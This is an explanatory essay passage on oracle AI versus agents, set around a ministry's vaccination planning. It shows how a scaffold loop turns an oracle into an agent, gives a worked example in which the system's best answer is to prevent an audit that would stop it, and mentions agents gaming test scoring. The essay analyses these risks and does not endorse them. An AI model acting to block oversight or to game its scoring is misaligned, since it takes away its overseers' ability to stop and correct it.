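When the ministry asks how many people will die under its vaccination plan, people have already chosen the plan, and the oracle searches only for the right number. That number may be wrong or may change what people do, but the oracle can't introduce the idea of sealing off a province unless somebody asks about it. If the ministry instead asks for the best plan, the oracle comes up with the options and ranks them, and how strange the options get depends on the strength of its search.

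In the model above, asking about one plan carries a risk of one in a million, and asking which of ten drafts is best carries a risk of one in 100,000. The second risk is probably lower in reality, because people have read all ten drafts.

Phrasing every question as a request for a forecast would not protect the ministry. A program could generate a million plans, ask for a forecast of the toll under each, and sort the results, and the ministry would have a 63% chance of ending up with a disaster at the top of the list. Searching the list by halves would cut the million questions to twenty but would not cut the risk, which depends on how many options have been compared by the time someone acts, however the comparison is divided into questions.

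A forecast can also contain a plan that somebody else searched for. For example, the answer to "What vaccine will doctors be using in ten years?" is a vaccine design. This question is still safer than asking for the best possible vaccine, because doctors will have tested the one they use, and people who care about more than one number will have chosen it. Asking what the ministry's epidemiologists would recommend after six months of work is safer still. The answer comes from roughly the distribution that a cautious quantilizer would start from, without the quantilizer's selection for high scores.

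If the ministry asks only for forecasts, it gives up the most when its staff have run out of ideas, because that is when it most wants help. If it then asks for plans, it can at least ask for several different ones, with the worst effects of each, and keep the search small enough that a disastrous answer would be unlikely.

### From an oracle to an agent in four steps

So far a person has read each answer before anything happened. A short program, or scaffold, can replace her, and the simplest one for the ministry would do the following:

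1. Send the oracle the latest figures and ask which next action would lead to the lowest toll at the end of the year.
2. Carry out the action by sending the order, making the payment or publishing the notice.
3. Add the result to the figures.
4. Go back to the first step.

The oracle still only answers questions, and it may retain nothing after each answer. But the oracle and the program together choose actions based on predicted outcomes, as an agent does. The question contains the goal, the file of figures serves as memory, and the second step provides the ability to act.

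The combined system can also acquire aims that nobody gave it. Suppose 30,000 people will die if the program runs until December, and 36,000 will die if an audit in June stops it. If the audit has a 20% chance of stopping the program, preventing it would save an expected 1,200 lives. If the best alternative is a new hospital ward that would save 800, the correct answer to the question in step 1 is to prevent the audit. An accuracy maximiser would resist being switched off to protect its later scores. This oracle has no later scores to protect and no preference about the audit, and gives that answer only because preventing the audit leads to the fewest expected deaths.

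Making the oracle myopic wouldn't help, because the long horizon comes from the question. The ministry would have to shorten that horizon, for instance by asking only about deaths in the next week, before the audit could make any difference. Other limits belong in the second step, where the program could refuse any action outside a fixed list, stop after a set number of rounds, or wait for a person's signature before doing anything irreversible. A harm guardrail like Scientist AI's could also check each answer before the program acts on it.

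A loop can also work if the program asks what a skilled epidemic manager would do next, rather than which action is best, and then takes that action. As with any imitation, the system takes on the manager's aims along with her skill, but no search picks out extreme actions. Early agents built from language models worked roughly this way, since a model that had learned to continue text about people doing things could also continue a record of its own actions.

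Officials can complete the loop in place of a program if they get used to carrying out every answer within the hour without reading it closely. The right to refuse a plan protects least against this version, because the habit forms after the oracle has been right for years.

### Why people close the loop

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will close the gap between answers and actions because doing so is profitable. One of his reasons is Amdahl's law. If one step of a process takes a share $h$ of the total time and is not sped up, speeding up every other step can make the whole process at most $1/h$ times as fast.

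If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even an instantaneous algorithm can at most double the firm's speed. Suppose the ministry's oracle takes six minutes to answer and an official takes 54 minutes to check the answer. Speeding up the oracle would save at most 10% of the time and would increase the official's share of the remaining delay, while removing the official's check would save 90%.

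Gwern also cites the history of advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from moves the program suggested. By about 2007 human mistakes, sometimes a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Eventually the players' main contribution was preparing openings beforehand, and having them check each move did more harm than good.

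Chess is an easy case for removing people because it has a single, agreed measure of success. A minister who rejects the sealed province is applying a value that the objective left out, rather than making a mistake that a better program would avoid, so her judgment would still be needed however much the oracle improved. But outsiders would find it hard to tell her refusal from a mistaken one, and a rival ministry that had dropped the checks would look faster and, by its own figures, more successful.

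Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as more useful. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and what experiment to run next. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the result is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial does. An oracle that could order blood tests in the province it was least sure about would forecast better than one that waited for the hospitals' reports. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent, with enough experience to learn when acting helps, must do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions.

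The proof is sound but weaker than it seems, because the gap between the two could be tiny. Many of Gwern's examples also take place inside the computer, such as a network focusing on one part of an image, and an oracle can do all of that without affecting anyone. Only choices that affect the outside world, such as ordering the blood tests, give up the safety of an oracle. People can make those choices themselves from a list the oracle provides, though this takes longer. Karnofsky proposed almost exactly this. His tool would explain what further data it needed and why, and the programmers would let it collect some kinds without review once experience had shown that this was safe.

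Karnofsky also answered the competitive argument, saying that anyone who releases a powerful agent to get ahead of rivals is already ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to use a theory of how to make agents safe. He thought this danger called for security measures against reckless people rather than giving up on tools. This is a fair reply to the institute he was criticising, but it means accepting that tools may not remain the norm without enforcement.

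*In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, a forum post signed "Steve", went further and argued that oracles make enforcement easier. Steve expected that society would eventually have to forbid some profitable kind of AI, regardless of technical progress, and argued that "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen" is a clearer rule than any limit on how much an agent may do. Outside auditors might be able to verify compliance. He also hoped that oracles would be technically harder to turn into unrestricted agents than other safe designs would be, though probably not by much. In 2022 he added a note that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

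The rule is clear about the oracle but doesn't cover whoever reads the screen. The ministry's four-step program could comply by using a camera to read the pixels. To close that gap, the rule would have to cover every program and office that acts on the answers, and it would then no longer draw a clear line. One reader of the post objected that people could stay formally in the loop without making much difference. He also objected that a company whose systems had steadily become more capable would always argue that the next upgrade was still permitted.

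The engineer Eric Drexler disagreed about where the economics lead. In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that AI research naturally produces a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with bounded time and resources. One service might design a vaccine, another check the design for faults, and a third plan the deliveries. Together, the services could do anything a single superintelligent agent could, including developing better services, without any of them having a long-term goal of its own. People could ask competing services for plans, have other services criticise those plans, and then choose among them. Drexler argued that nobody would need a general agent to get these benefits, though he didn't deny that somebody could build one.

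In terms of the ministry's loop, Drexler expects many short loops that end when the job is done. Gwern expects pressure to lengthen these loops and remove the people between them.

By late 2026 agents are ordinary commercial products. Companies use them to write and run code, search for information and operate other software. Developers commonly build them by putting a scaffold around a language model and training the model further on whole tasks. This is fairly strong support for Gwern's economic argument, because models that mostly answered questions came first and many customers soon wanted systems that would also do the work. The support for his argument about intelligence is more mixed, because these models still get much of their knowledge from predicting text, which is about as far from acting in the world as training can be.

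Drexler's picture fits how people mostly use the agents. They assign a task with an end, and the agent stops when it finishes or fails. The picture fits less well with how developers build the agents, because one general model often designs, criticises and plans, where he expected separate services. The instruction and the scaffold are then the main limits on a task, and a customer can change either in an afternoon.

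Limiting a system's task doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will be limited either, since agents under test sometimes game the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. This is no evidence that a model which only prints forecasts would do the same, but it is relevant to how such a model might behave if a ministry connected it to its payment system and asked it for the next action.
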